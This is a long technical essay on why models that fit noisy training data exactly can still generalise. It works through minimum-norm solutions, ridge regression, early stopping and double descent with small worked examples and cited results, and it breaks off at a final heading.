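# Fitting training data exactly: its effect on generalisation and on regularisation

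## What it means to fit exactly, to generalise and to regularise

In supervised machine learning, a training procedure takes a set of examples, each an input paired with a label, and adjusts a model's parameters until its predictions come close to the labels. A model generalises when it also predicts well for inputs outside the training set. Statisticians long taught that a model should not follow its training labels too closely, because real labels contain errors and chance variation, and they developed methods to prevent this, called regularisation. Modern neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples and can match every label, including the wrong ones, yet many still predict well on new inputs.

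Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn still treat the success of neural networks that fit their training data exactly as an open puzzle in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). Classical theory explains good prediction by a simple class of models or by deliberately fitting the data less closely, and neither applies to these networks. The best-known evidence is a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose image classifiers could fit random labels almost perfectly but did well on new images after training on the real labels.

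### Six data points

A very small regression problem can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose the true relation between input and label is y = x, and each label is correct with probability 10/12, too high by 0.5 with probability 1/12, and too low by 0.5 with probability 1/12. The training inputs are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only the label at 0.4 is wrong, at 0.9 instead of 0.4. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015) includes a similar figure with a single noisy point at x = 0.4; the numbers here are only for illustration.

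Label noise is the part of a label that nobody could predict from the input. Its variance, written σ², is 1/6 × 0.25, or about 0.042. Training error is the average squared gap between prediction and label over the six examples. Test error is the expected squared gap for a fresh example whose input is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Fresh labels are also noisy, so no predictor can have a test error below 0.042. Excess risk is the test error minus this minimum. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) defines it in general as a predictor's expected loss minus the smallest expected loss that any function attains. With squared error, it equals the average squared distance between the prediction and the truth.

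Here are five predictors for the six points:

| Predictor | Training error | Excess risk | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, y = x | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Least-squares line, y = 0.119 + 0.929x | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| The same line with narrow spikes | 0 | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| Straight segments joining the points | 0 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Polynomial of degree five | 0 | 0.078 | 0.120 |

The spiked line follows the least-squares line except within 0.01 of each training input, where it runs straight to the label and back. In regression, an exact fit (or interpolation) means that every residual, the label minus the prediction, is zero. The true function has the highest training error of the five predictors. The last three all fit exactly, so training error can't be used to rank them, though the worst has more than eight times the excess risk of the best.

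Bias and variance describe a fitting method over many possible samples. Suppose we keep the six inputs, draw new labels many times and refit each time. The bias at an input is the gap between the average prediction there and the truth, and the variance is the spread of the predictions around their average. The expected squared error is squared bias plus variance plus σ². *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) starts from this decomposition. A flat line at the mean of the labels has low variance (0.007) but high bias (average squared bias 0.083). The least-squares line has no bias here and an average variance of 0.012. Joining the points also gives no bias, but the variance rises to 0.028. The classical advice is to choose a degree of flexibility that keeps the sum of squared bias and variance small.

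The polynomial of degree five has six coefficients, as many as there are examples, and only one choice of them fits every point. The size at which an exact fit first becomes possible is called the interpolation threshold. Test error often peaks near this threshold and falls again for larger models, a pattern known as double descent. A polynomial of degree six has seven coefficients and is overparameterised, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than examples. Adding any constant multiple of x(x − 0.2)(x − 0.4)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.8)(x − 1) to an exact fit gives another exact fit, because this product is zero at all six inputs. There are therefore infinitely many exact fits, and any two of them differ at every input except the six training inputs.

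### Exact fits in classification

When labels are categories, the requirement is weaker. Wyner and colleagues call a classifier interpolating if it assigns the correct label to every training example. Most classifiers compute a numerical score and predict the category from its sign, so they interpolate if the score for every training example has the correct sign, whatever its size.

Training, however, usually minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of errors, and that loss can keep falling after the training error reaches zero. With labels of +1 and −1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label times the score. The prediction is correct when m is positive. The loss is 0.31 at m = 1, 0.007 at m = 5 and 0.00005 at m = 10. Scaling up all the weights of a linear classifier with no errors therefore lowers its loss without changing any predictions, and no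 finite weights bring the loss to zero. Zero training error and zero training loss are different conditions, and *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) plots them separately.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) describes label noise as the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. In its two-category example, the clean label has a 20% chance of being flipped for half of the inputs and a 10% chance for the other half. Even the best possible classifier is then wrong on 15% of new examples, and excess risk is the error rate above that 15%.

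### The textbook argument and its weak step

The objection to fitting training data exactly is old and widely shared. Bartlett and colleagues note that most classical texts give the rule of thumb that a model which fits noisy data too well will not generalise. Belkin cites a book on non-parametric statistics that dismisses a procedure because its result might interpolate the data and "hence is not a reasonable estimate". Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), report a broad consensus that interpolation has poor statistical properties and deserves no further thought.

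Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Training labels contain noise.
2. A model that fits the labels exactly reproduces that noise at the training inputs.
3. Its predictions at new inputs therefore carry the noise as well.

The first premise holds for most real data, and the second is true by definition, since any exact fit to the six points must predict 0.9 at x = 0.4. The conclusion also follows in one setting, where the test inputs are the same as the training inputs but have fresh labels. The prediction is the truth plus the old noise, the new label is the truth plus new noise, and the expected squared difference is 2σ². As Curth points out, this holds for every exact fit, whatever its form or number of parameters, so no exact fit to noisy labels can be harmless here. Curth traces much of the textbook intuition to this setting, which statisticians call a fixed design and for a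 long time usually assumed.

For new inputs, which are machine learning's main concern, the step from premise 2 to the conclusion assumes without justification that noise stored at the training points must spread to the points between them. The labels determine an exact fit's values only at the six training inputs, and its values in between depend on which exact fit is chosen. If straight segments join the points, the noise variance at a midpoint is σ²/2, half that at the training inputs. The spiked line confines the noise to a few narrow parts of the interval, and as the spikes get narrower, its excess risk falls to that of the least-squares line. The degree-five polynomial, by contrast, spreads the noise. Because of one bad label at 0.4, it predicts −0.31 at x = 0.1, where the truth is 0.1 and both neighbouring labels are correct.

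Wyner and colleagues make the same point for classification. They spread 20 points over a square, with no two in the same row or column of a 20-by-20 grid, and let each label be +1 with probability 0.75 regardless of position. The best rule is therefore to predict +1 everywhere. Five of the 20 labels are −1, and an exact fit must predict −1 at those points. If it does so only in the grid cell around each point, it departs from the best rule on 5 of 400 cells, or 1.25% of the square. If it can use only the horizontal coordinate, it must predict −1 throughout each point's column, which amounts to 25% of the square. Where a fit departs from the best rule, its error probability is 0.75 instead of 0.25, so the excess risk is about 0.006 for the fit that uses both coordinates and 0.125 for the fit that uses only one.

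Several authors describe this gap between training points and new points. Bartlett and colleagues split an exact fit into a simple component that predicts and a spiky one that fits the noise. Nikolaou separates the noise that a model stores from the noise that affects its predictions at new inputs, and reports excess risks from 0.001 to 0.131 for five learners that had all fitted the same noisy labels.

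None of this makes exact fitting safe. I drew the spiked line by hand, and its existence is no reason to expect a training procedure to produce anything close to it.

An exact fit can also fail at new inputs when the training labels contain no noise. Curth's example is the rule that copies the label of the nearest training point. Its predictions are biased wherever that point is some distance from the new input.

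Classical theory does not settle the matter either. Its theorems guarantee that training error and test error are close when the class of models is simple enough. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a richer class lacks this guarantee, but that the theorems do not imply its models must predict badly. When a model fits noisy labels exactly, its training error is zero and its test error is at least the noise level, so no such guarantee could place the two closer than that, however much data there is.

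### Three questions

The six points show that an exact fit can harm prediction very little or a great deal. The usual standard for judging this is consistency, which *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) defines as excess risk that converges to zero as the training set grows. An exact fit that doesn't meet this standard can still be useful if its excess risk settles at a small value.

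When several solutions fit the training data exactly, the training procedure determines which one is found, since the labels are the same for all of them. The procedure's tendency to reach some exact fits rather than others is its implicit bias. Oliveira and Savazzi (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations*, describe it as the optimiser's own dynamics favouring particular minimisers without any penalty. In linear regression, for instance, gradient descent from zero weights arrives at the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest weights. Many papers call this "implicit regularisation", which can be confusing because regularisation in the older sense gives up some fit to the training data, while implicit bias only selects among exact fits.

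An explicit penalty is a term added to the training objective, such as a multiple of the squared size of the weights. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a penalty changes the objective, while step size, starting point and stopping time change the path that training takes through the parameters. Early stopping, like a penalty, can still leave the training data imperfectly fitted. Whether a looser fit helps is both an empirical and a theoretical question. Liang and Rakhlin (2018) note in *Just Interpolate* that theory treats the strength of a ridge penalty as a way to balance bias against variance, yet in practice the best strength is often zero. Belkin points to models where some regularisation is provably better than an exact fit.

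It is tempting to think of a penalty as a way of choosing among exact fits, but for ridge regression this is almost never literally true. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared residuals plus δ times the squared norm of the weights. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, give its solution in closed form. At the training inputs the predictions are K(K + δI)⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels, I is the identity matrix and K holds the inner products between training inputs. Subtracting them from y leaves the residuals:

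y − K(K + δI)⁻¹y = δ(K + δI)⁻¹y

For any positive δ, the matrix (K + δI)⁻¹ is invertible, so the residuals are all zero only if every label is zero. Along a direction in which K has eigenvalue 1, a penalty of 0.1 leaves 9% of the labels' component unfitted, and a penalty of 0.001 leaves 0.1%. If an exact fit exists, the residuals vanish as δ shrinks to zero, and the solution in this ridgeless limit is the minimum-norm one. A penalised classifier, by contrast, can get every training label right even if its scores are well short of where the loss alone would push them.

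## The minimum-norm solution and how training reaches it

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero weights reaches the minimum-norm solution. The proof needs only some linear algebra, and it shows what changes if training starts from other weights, stops early or includes a penalty.

A linear model with weights w predicts the inner product of w with the input. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and let y be the vector of their labels. Xw lists the predictions, and an exact fit is any w with Xw = y. Suppose no training input is a weighted sum of the others. Then XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between training inputs, has an inverse, and exact fits exist for any labels.

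### From zero to the shortest exact fit

Gradient descent lowers half the average squared error by repeating the update

w ← w + (η/n) Xᵀ(y − Xw),

where η is the step size. The vector y − Xw holds the residuals, and multiplying it by Xᵀ gives the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its residual. The end point follows in four steps:

1. Every update adds a weighted sum of the training inputs. If w starts at zero, it therefore always has the form Xᵀa, where a is a list of n coefficients. The vectors of this form make up the span of the training inputs.
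2. Each update multiplies the residual vector by I − (η/n)XXᵀ. In a direction where XXᵀ/n has eigenvalue s, the residual shrinks by the factor 1 − ηs. If η is less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, all these factors lie between 0 and 1, so the residuals tend to zero.
3. The span contains only one exact fit. Putting w = Xᵀa into Xw = y gives XXᵀa = y, and the only solution is a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Gradient descent must therefore end at ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.
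4. Any other exact fit equals ŵ + v for some non-zero v with Xv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to every training input, and hence to ŵ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of ŵ + v is ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖², so ŵ is the shortest exact fit.

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues call the result well known and prove it in much the same way. Belkin adds that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from one or a few examples, also ends at ŵ if it starts from zero. Its updates are also combinations of training inputs, and in this setting it converges even with a fixed step size.

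Training reaches weights with a small norm entirely because of the starting point and the form of the updates, which makes this the simplest case of implicit bias.

The formula for ŵ is linear in the labels. If y consists of clean labels Xw* plus noise ε, then ŵ is the projection of the true weights w* onto the span of the training inputs, plus Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, the shortest weights that reproduce the noise. Training therefore misses any part of w* perpendicular to all the training inputs and fits all of the noise, so ŵ can predict poorly even though it is the shortest exact fit.

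### One example and two weights

If the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 5, the weight vectors that fit it exactly are the points on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, such as (5, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2.5). XXᵀ is the number 1² + 2² = 5, so the formula gives ŵ = (1, 2)·5/5 = (1, 2). Its length is 2.24, compared with 2.5 for (0, 2.5) and 5 for (5, 0).

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent from (0, 0) goes to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the residual each time. It approaches (1, 2) along a straight line because every update is a multiple of the input (1, 2).

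If training starts from (3, 0) instead, the prediction is 3 and the residual is 2. The updates are still multiples of (1, 2), so the weights move in that direction until they reach the line of exact fits at (3, 0) + 0.4·(1, 2) = (3.4, 0.8). This is the closest exact fit to the start, at a distance of 0.89, whereas (1, 2) is 2.83 away. The start is the sum of 0.6·(1, 2), which lies in the span, and (2.4, −1.2), which is perpendicular to it. Training corrects the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Both solutions predict 5 at the training input, but for a new input (1, 0), the solution (1, 2) predicts 1 and (3.4, 0.8) predicts 3.4.

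The same reasoning works for any number of examples. From a start w₀, gradient descent ends at w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀), the exact fit nearest to w₀. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, derive this from an inequality that covers many other losses. Let f be a convex loss that is also smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at no more than some rate L. If the step size η is at most 1/L, then after T steps, for every weight vector z,

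f(w_T) − f(z) ≤ (‖w₀ − z‖² − ‖w_T − z‖²) / (2ηT).

If z is any minimiser of f, the left side cannot be negative, so w_T is no farther from z than w₀ is. When the minimisers form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set, as the exact fits do, Paik and colleagues show that the only end point that satisfies this condition for every z is the minimiser nearest to the start.

The solution with the smallest norm depends on the units of the features, the separate coordinates of an input. If the second feature is recorded in units ten times as large, the example (1, 2) becomes (1, 0.2), and the minimum-norm solution becomes (4.81, 0.96). For a new input of (0, 1) in the old units, this solution predicts 0.10, while the earlier one predicted 2. Changing the optimiser or the way the model uses its parameters can also change which norm training minimises.

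### Ridge regression as its penalty vanishes

For the same example, ridge regression minimises

(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so λw equals the residual times (1, 2). The solution is therefore c·(1, 2) for some number c. Its residual is 5 − 5c, so λc = 5 − 5c. Solving for c gives the weights 5/(5 + λ)·(1, 2). With λ = 1, the prediction at the training input is 4.17. With λ = 0.05, the weights are (0.99, 1.98) and the prediction is 4.95, still short of the target of 5. As λ goes to zero, the weights tend to (1, 2).

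For any positive λ the objective has just one minimum, so training ends at the same point wherever it starts. Gradient descent from (3, 0) now also shrinks the perpendicular part (2.4, −1.2) to zero, though slowly if λ is small. Given enough time, training from (3, 0) therefore ends very close to (1, 2) with a tiny penalty, but at (3.4, 0.8) with no penalty.

With n examples, let ridge minimise the average squared error plus λ‖w‖². The solution has two equivalent forms:

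(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

The two forms of the ridge solution are equal because (XᵀX + nλI)Xᵀ and Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI) are the same matrix. When there are more weights than examples, XᵀX has no inverse, so the first form is undefined at λ = 0. XXᵀ does have an inverse, so the second form is still defined there, and its ridgeless limit is ŵ.

### Stopping early and penalising as filters

Stopping gradient descent before it reaches an exact fit also leaves the weights smaller than ŵ. We can compare this with a penalty by looking at each singular direction of X separately. Each direction has an eigenvalue s of XXᵀ/n, equal to the squared singular value of X divided by n, which measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction.

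After k steps from zero, gradient descent has fitted a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ of the labels' component in a direction. For small steps this is close to 1 − e^(−ts), where t = ηk is the total training time. Ridge fits the fraction s/(s + λ). Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare the two filters with the stopping time set to t = 1/λ, which gives these fractions:

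| s/λ | Fitted by ridge | Fitted by stopped descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.995% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% to over 40 decimal places |

Ridge and gradient descent nearly agree in directions with little variance, where both fit a fraction of about s/λ. In directions with a lot of variance, ridge leaves a fraction of about λ/s unfitted, while gradient descent leaves an exponentially small fraction. *Gradient Descent as a Shrinkage Operator for Spectral Bias* (2025) lists as a drawback of ridge that it shrinks every component, even the leading ones. In the two-weight example, where s is 5, setting λ = 0.05 corresponds to stopping at t = 20. Ridge then predicts 4.95, and gradient descent is within 10⁻⁴² of 5.

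With a single direction, every early-stopped solution is also a ridge solution for some λ, but this is no longer true with two or more different eigenvalues. For example, with λ = 0.1 and eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1, ridge fits 91% of the first component and 50% of the second. Gradient descent reaches 91% of the first at t = 2.4 and 50% of the second at t = 6.9, so no single stopping time matches ridge on both. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that using a separate stopping time for each direction can reproduce ridge exactly, but presents this as a way to compare the methods, not to train.

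Ali and colleagues show that gradient descent stopped at time t minimises a penalised objective, but with a different penalty from ridge. In each direction the penalty's strength is s/(e^(ts) − 1). This is about 1/t where s is small, as in ridge with λ = 1/t, but only 0.00045/t where s = 10/t. The penalty therefore depends on the training inputs, and it nearly vanishes in the directions where they vary most.

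### What the difference does to the error

Suppose that the labels are Xw* plus noise of variance σ². The error in each direction then has two sources, the signal left unfitted (bias) and the noise that the model has fitted (variance). At t = 1/λ, ridge leaves a fraction 1/(1 + ts) of the signal and gradient descent leaves e^(−ts), which is always smaller. Gradient descent fits more of the noise, but not much more. The ratio of the two variances is

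[(1 − e^(−ts))(1 + ts)/(ts)]²,

and its largest value, reached near ts = 1.8, is 1.69.

Adding up the directions gives the main result of Ali and colleagues. The expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights is at most 1.69 times as large for gradient descent as for ridge, at every stopping time and for any training inputs. The same bound holds for predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, they could prove it only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. This is because new inputs vary along the population's directions, which differ from those of the training sample, so the two methods' errors no longer separate direction by direction.

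Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, removed most of this restriction. They prove that for every regression problem in a broad class, every sample size and every λ ≥ 0, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk at most a constant times that of ridge. This holds with high probability over the training inputs. The assumptions are:

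- The problem is well specified, meaning that the expected label really is a linear function of the input, and the noise has constant variance.
- After a linear change of coordinates that gives them unit variance and no correlation, the features are independent and have light tails.
- The variance of the signal is at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance.
- The step size is below the usual stability limit, and a technical symmetry condition holds.

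Gaussian inputs with Gaussian noise fit this description. The proof has two cases. In the first, ridge fits so much noise that its excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of σ². Gradient descent can then match ridge, up to a constant, by not training at all, because zero weights have an excess risk equal to the signal variance. In the second case, stopping at time t = 1/λ is enough.

The reverse statement is false. Even with the best λ, ridge can be polynomially worse, which means that the ratio of the two excess risks grows like a power of n. Wu and colleagues show this for problems where the i-th largest variance is at most of order i⁻ᵃ and a number r describes how strongly the true weights concentrate in the high-variance directions. With a = 2, their formulas give these worst-case rates for the excess risk, ignoring logarithmic factors:

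| r | Gradient descent | Ridge, best λ | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n^(−0.29) | n^(−0.29) | n^(−0.20) |
| 0.5 | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.67) | n^(−0.67) |
| 2 | n^(−0.89) | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.89) |

Gradient descent achieves the best possible rate for every r, while ridge achieves it only up to r = 1. This difference comes from their filters. When most of the signal lies in a few strong directions, ridge can reduce its bias there only by lowering λ, which lets in noise from all the other directions. Stopped gradient descent has almost no bias in the strong directions.

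However, the constant factor in the theorem matters. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) compares the exact limiting risks, rather than the rates, of all methods that filter singular directions. If every direction has the same variance in the population, tuned ridge is the best of these methods, so gradient descent can at most equal it. If a few directions have extra variance, the best method is instead self-distillation, which fits a ridge model and then fits further ridge models to a mixture of the labels and the previous model's predictions.

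### One pass through the data

The last column of the table is for one-pass stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses each example for only one update. Wu and colleagues analyse a version whose step size decays in stages. They find that it can be polynomially better than gradient descent on some problems and polynomially worse on others. SGD does worse in the table's first row because it has only n updates of limited size, too few to learn the signal in the low-variance directions.

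The case where SGD does better is less obvious. The inputs have d ≥ n² features. The first feature has variance n^(−0.9) and a true weight of n^(0.45), so it contributes a variance of 1 to the labels. The other features each have variance 1/d and a true weight of zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the excess risk is then at least of order n^(−0.2) for gradient descent at every stopping time, but at most of order log(n)/n for SGD. The result holds even if the labels contain no noise and training continues to an exact fit.

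The n^(−0.2) arises because the irrelevant features act like a ridge penalty. Their combined squared length is about 1 for each input, and they are nearly orthogonal between examples, so they add approximately the identity matrix to XXᵀ, as ridge does when nλ = 1. The first weight is therefore too small by a fraction 1/(1 + n^(0.1)), even though the objective has no penalty, and the square of this fraction is of order n^(−0.2). During training, the weights on the irrelevant features absorb the residuals, and the first weight stops growing. In SGD, each update uses a fresh example whose irrelevant features are nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The weights already learned on these features do not reduce the new residual, so the first weight continues to grow.

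SGD's advantage appears only at sample sizes far beyond any real dataset. With a million noiseless examples, the same calculation gives an excess risk of about 0.04 for gradient descent's exact fit, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. SGD with the step sizes in the theorem has an excess risk of at least about 0.75, because its updates have moved the first weight only a small part of the way. The example proves that no general theorem can show that gradient descent always generalises better than SGD, but it is a poor guide to choosing between them.

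Wu and colleagues also identify a large class of problems where gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than SGD. The condition is that, for any threshold μ, the variances below μ sum to at most a constant times μ times the number of variances above μ. Variances that decay exponentially, or like i⁻ᵃ with a > 1, satisfy this condition, but those in the example with one strong feature and d − 1 weak ones do not. The condition essentially excludes the problems in which an exact fit to noisy labels can be harmless.

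Wu, in *A Statistical View Implicit Regularization*, points out that tuned SGD with several passes over the data, sampled without replacement, is at least as good as both one-pass SGD and gradient descent. This is because stopping after the first pass gives one-pass SGD, and taking very small steps gives gradient descent. SGD that samples with replacement is no better than gradient descent.

### Bounds for other losses

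These risk comparisons rely on explicit formulas that exist only for squared loss. A looser link between stopping and penalising holds for every smooth convex loss. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compare the weights w after t steps from zero with the weights u that minimise the loss f plus (λ/2)‖u‖², where λ = 1/(ηt) and the step size is at most 1/L. The proof uses two inequalities. The first is the inequality from Paik and colleagues with z = u:

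f(w) + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ f(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

The second holds because u minimises the penalised loss, which curves upwards at least as fast as the penalty does:

f(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ f(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Adding them and cancelling gives ‖w − u‖ ≤ ‖w‖/√2. The penalised solution u is therefore within 0.71‖w‖ of w, and the angle between the two is at most 45 degrees. The bound also implies that ‖w‖ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times ‖u‖.

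The bounds hold at every stopping time and require no assumptions about the data, but they are loose, because two weight vectors 40 degrees apart can make very different predictions. No tighter bound of this kind holds for all smooth convex losses, since the two paths can end at different minimisers as t grows and λ shrinks. In linear regression, both paths end at ŵ. In logistic regression on separable data, neither path has a finite end point, and early stopping has further effects.

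### Choosing when to stop

All of these guarantees show that a good stopping time exists, but finding it is about as hard as finding the best ridge penalty, since t corresponds to 1/λ. When the true weights have no preferred direction, Ali and colleagues give the best penalty as λ = dσ²/(nB), where d is the number of weights and B is the expected squared length of the true weights. The learner normally knows neither σ² nor B. Ali and colleagues found no formula for the best stopping time, but they prove that gradient descent with the best t has between 1 and 1.22 times the average risk of ridge with the best λ. In the paper on logistic regression, Wu and colleagues define their stopping time in terms of the true weights, and say that the result is not a practical algorithm.

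In practice people use cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. Hastie and colleagues prove that for ridge regression, choosing λ by leaving out one example at a time is asymptotically as good as knowing the best value. They expect the same for stopping times but do not prove it.

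## Test error near and beyond the point of exact fit

The minimum-norm solution's test error depends heavily on the number of parameters per training example. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the name double descent for a curve in which test error peaks near the interpolation threshold and then falls again. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) lists earlier papers, going back to 1989, that found similar curves in linear models and neural networks. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked the pattern because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularisation, which can hide the peak.

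Their clearest example uses 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each model is a minimum-norm least-squares fit using N random wave-like functions of the image. Test error follows the classical U shape until N reaches 10,000, where the model has no predictive ability. With more functions, the error drops below that of the best small model, and it is lowest in the limit of infinitely many functions.

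For networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, because each example has ten outputs to fit. By the same count, ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, may require a billion parameters. Belkin and colleagues also draw a double-descent curve for random forests, which average many decision trees, but its horizontal axis changes from leaves per tree to number of trees once the fit is exact. The second descent therefore comes from averaging a larger number of exact fits, and is weak evidence about the effect of making a single model larger.

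### Why the error peaks

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the two training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The correct labels are both 1, but noise raises the second to 1.5. With two weights and two examples, the only exact fit is (1, 5). The second weight is this large because the inputs differ by only 0.1 while the labels differ by 0.5. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the excess risk is the squared distance between the fitted and true weights, which is 25 here.

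Adding a third feature, with values 1 and −1 for the two examples and a true weight of zero, changes the minimum-norm solution to (1.25, 0.07, −0.25). This solution still fits the wrong label exactly, but its length is 1.27 instead of 5.10, and its excess risk is 0.13. The new feature helps because it separates the two inputs. If it had equalled 1 for both, the second weight would have stayed at 5.

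The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one. It measures how much errors in the labels can affect the solution. The third feature lowers it from 20 to just over 1. Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019) report in *Double descent in the condition number* that the condition number of random matrices also follows a double-descent curve.

The same reasoning gives the variance for any number of examples n and weights d, if the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and d is larger than n:

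1. To fit the noise in one label without changing the other n − 1 predictions, the weights must move along the part of that input perpendicular to all the other inputs. If this part has length ℓ, changing the prediction by 1 takes a move of length 1/ℓ.
2. The perpendicular part has d − n + 1 dimensions, so ℓ² averages d − n + 1. At d = n that is 1, although the whole input has a squared length of about n.
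3. The average of 1/ℓ² is 1/(d − n − 1). The noise in different labels is uncorrelated, so the n contributions add up to a variance of σ²n/(d − n − 1).

With 100 examples and σ² = 1, the variance is infinite at 100 or 101 weights, 100 at 102, 11 at 110, 1.01 at 200 and 0.11 at 1,000. Each extra feature gives every input another component that the other inputs do not share, so smaller weights can fit the same noise. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, Belkin and colleagues found that the norm of the fit fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000.

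### The formulas for equal-variance features

Hastie and colleagues derive the whole curve for independent features with mean zero and variance 1, a linear truth and noise of constant variance. The number of weights and the number of examples both go to infinity with a fixed ratio γ = d/n, and r² is the squared length of the true weights. The excess risk tends to

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

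Below the threshold, the fit has variance but no bias. Above it, the term σ²/(γ − 1) is the variance just derived, and r²(1 − 1/γ) is bias. The bias arises because the training inputs span only n of the d dimensions, so on average the exact fit captures a fraction 1/γ of the squared length of the true weights and misses the rest.

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of 5. The formulas give the following values, with the best ridge penalty in the last column:

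| γ | Bias | Variance | Excess risk, no penalty | Squared length of fitted weights | Excess risk, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 14.55 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 4.19 |

Between γ = 0.83 and γ = 1.25, the unpenalised fit is worse than predicting zero. Beyond the threshold, its excess risk falls to a minimum of 3.47 at γ = 1.81 and then rises back towards 5, because the bias grows faster than the variance shrinks. As *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses, double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better.

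The table also shows the effect of training a fixed model on more data. With 1,000 weights, the excess risk roughly triples from 3.5 to 10.45 as the number of examples rises from 500 to 909, then falls to 1 at 2,000 examples.

Hastie and colleagues prove that the limits in these formulas are the same for features drawn directly at random and for certain features computed by a random one-layer network, if the network's activation function has no linear part and the true weights have no preferred direction.

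However, this model of growth is odd, because the total signal stays at 5 and spreads over more features. In practice, a small model usually misses part of the signal, and a larger one captures more of it. Hastie and colleagues also cover this case, treating the missing signal as extra noise. If a share (1 + γ)⁻² of the signal lies outside the model, the best exact fit has a lower excess risk than the best small model. The minimum is 4.09 beyond the threshold, at γ = 2.8, and 4.59 below it, at γ = 0.22.

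### What the best penalty does to the peak

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. As in the comparison with early stopping, take one direction at a time, with eigenvalue s and ridge penalty λ. With equal-variance Gaussian features, each direction carries r²/d of the signal on average. Its expected contribution to the excess risk is

(r²/d) · λ²/(s + λ)² + (σ²/n) · s/(s + λ)²,

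where the first term is bias and the second is variance. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = σ²γ/r², the penalty in Ali and colleagues' formula, whatever the value of s. The same penalty is therefore best in every direction at once, and each direction then contributes σ²/(n(s + λ)).

Without a penalty, a direction with s above zero contributes σ²/(ns), which has no upper limit as s approaches zero. That is the source of the peak. With the best penalty, the contribution is at most σ²/(nλ) = r²/d, the cost of ignoring the direction entirely. Adding up the directions gives the limit in Hastie and colleagues:

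σ² · [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2λ).

At γ = 1, the best λ is 0.2 and gives an excess risk of 1.79, whereas the excess risk of the unpenalised fit has no finite limit. The excess risk of the penalised fit rises steadily with γ and has no peak.

Equal variances matter for this argument because they make one penalty right for all directions. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) shows that tuned ridge is the best of all continuous filters of the singular directions exactly when the squared true weights are, on average, equally large in directions of high and low variance. For some correlated features that break this condition, the best penalty is zero.

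### More data and larger models under a tuned penalty

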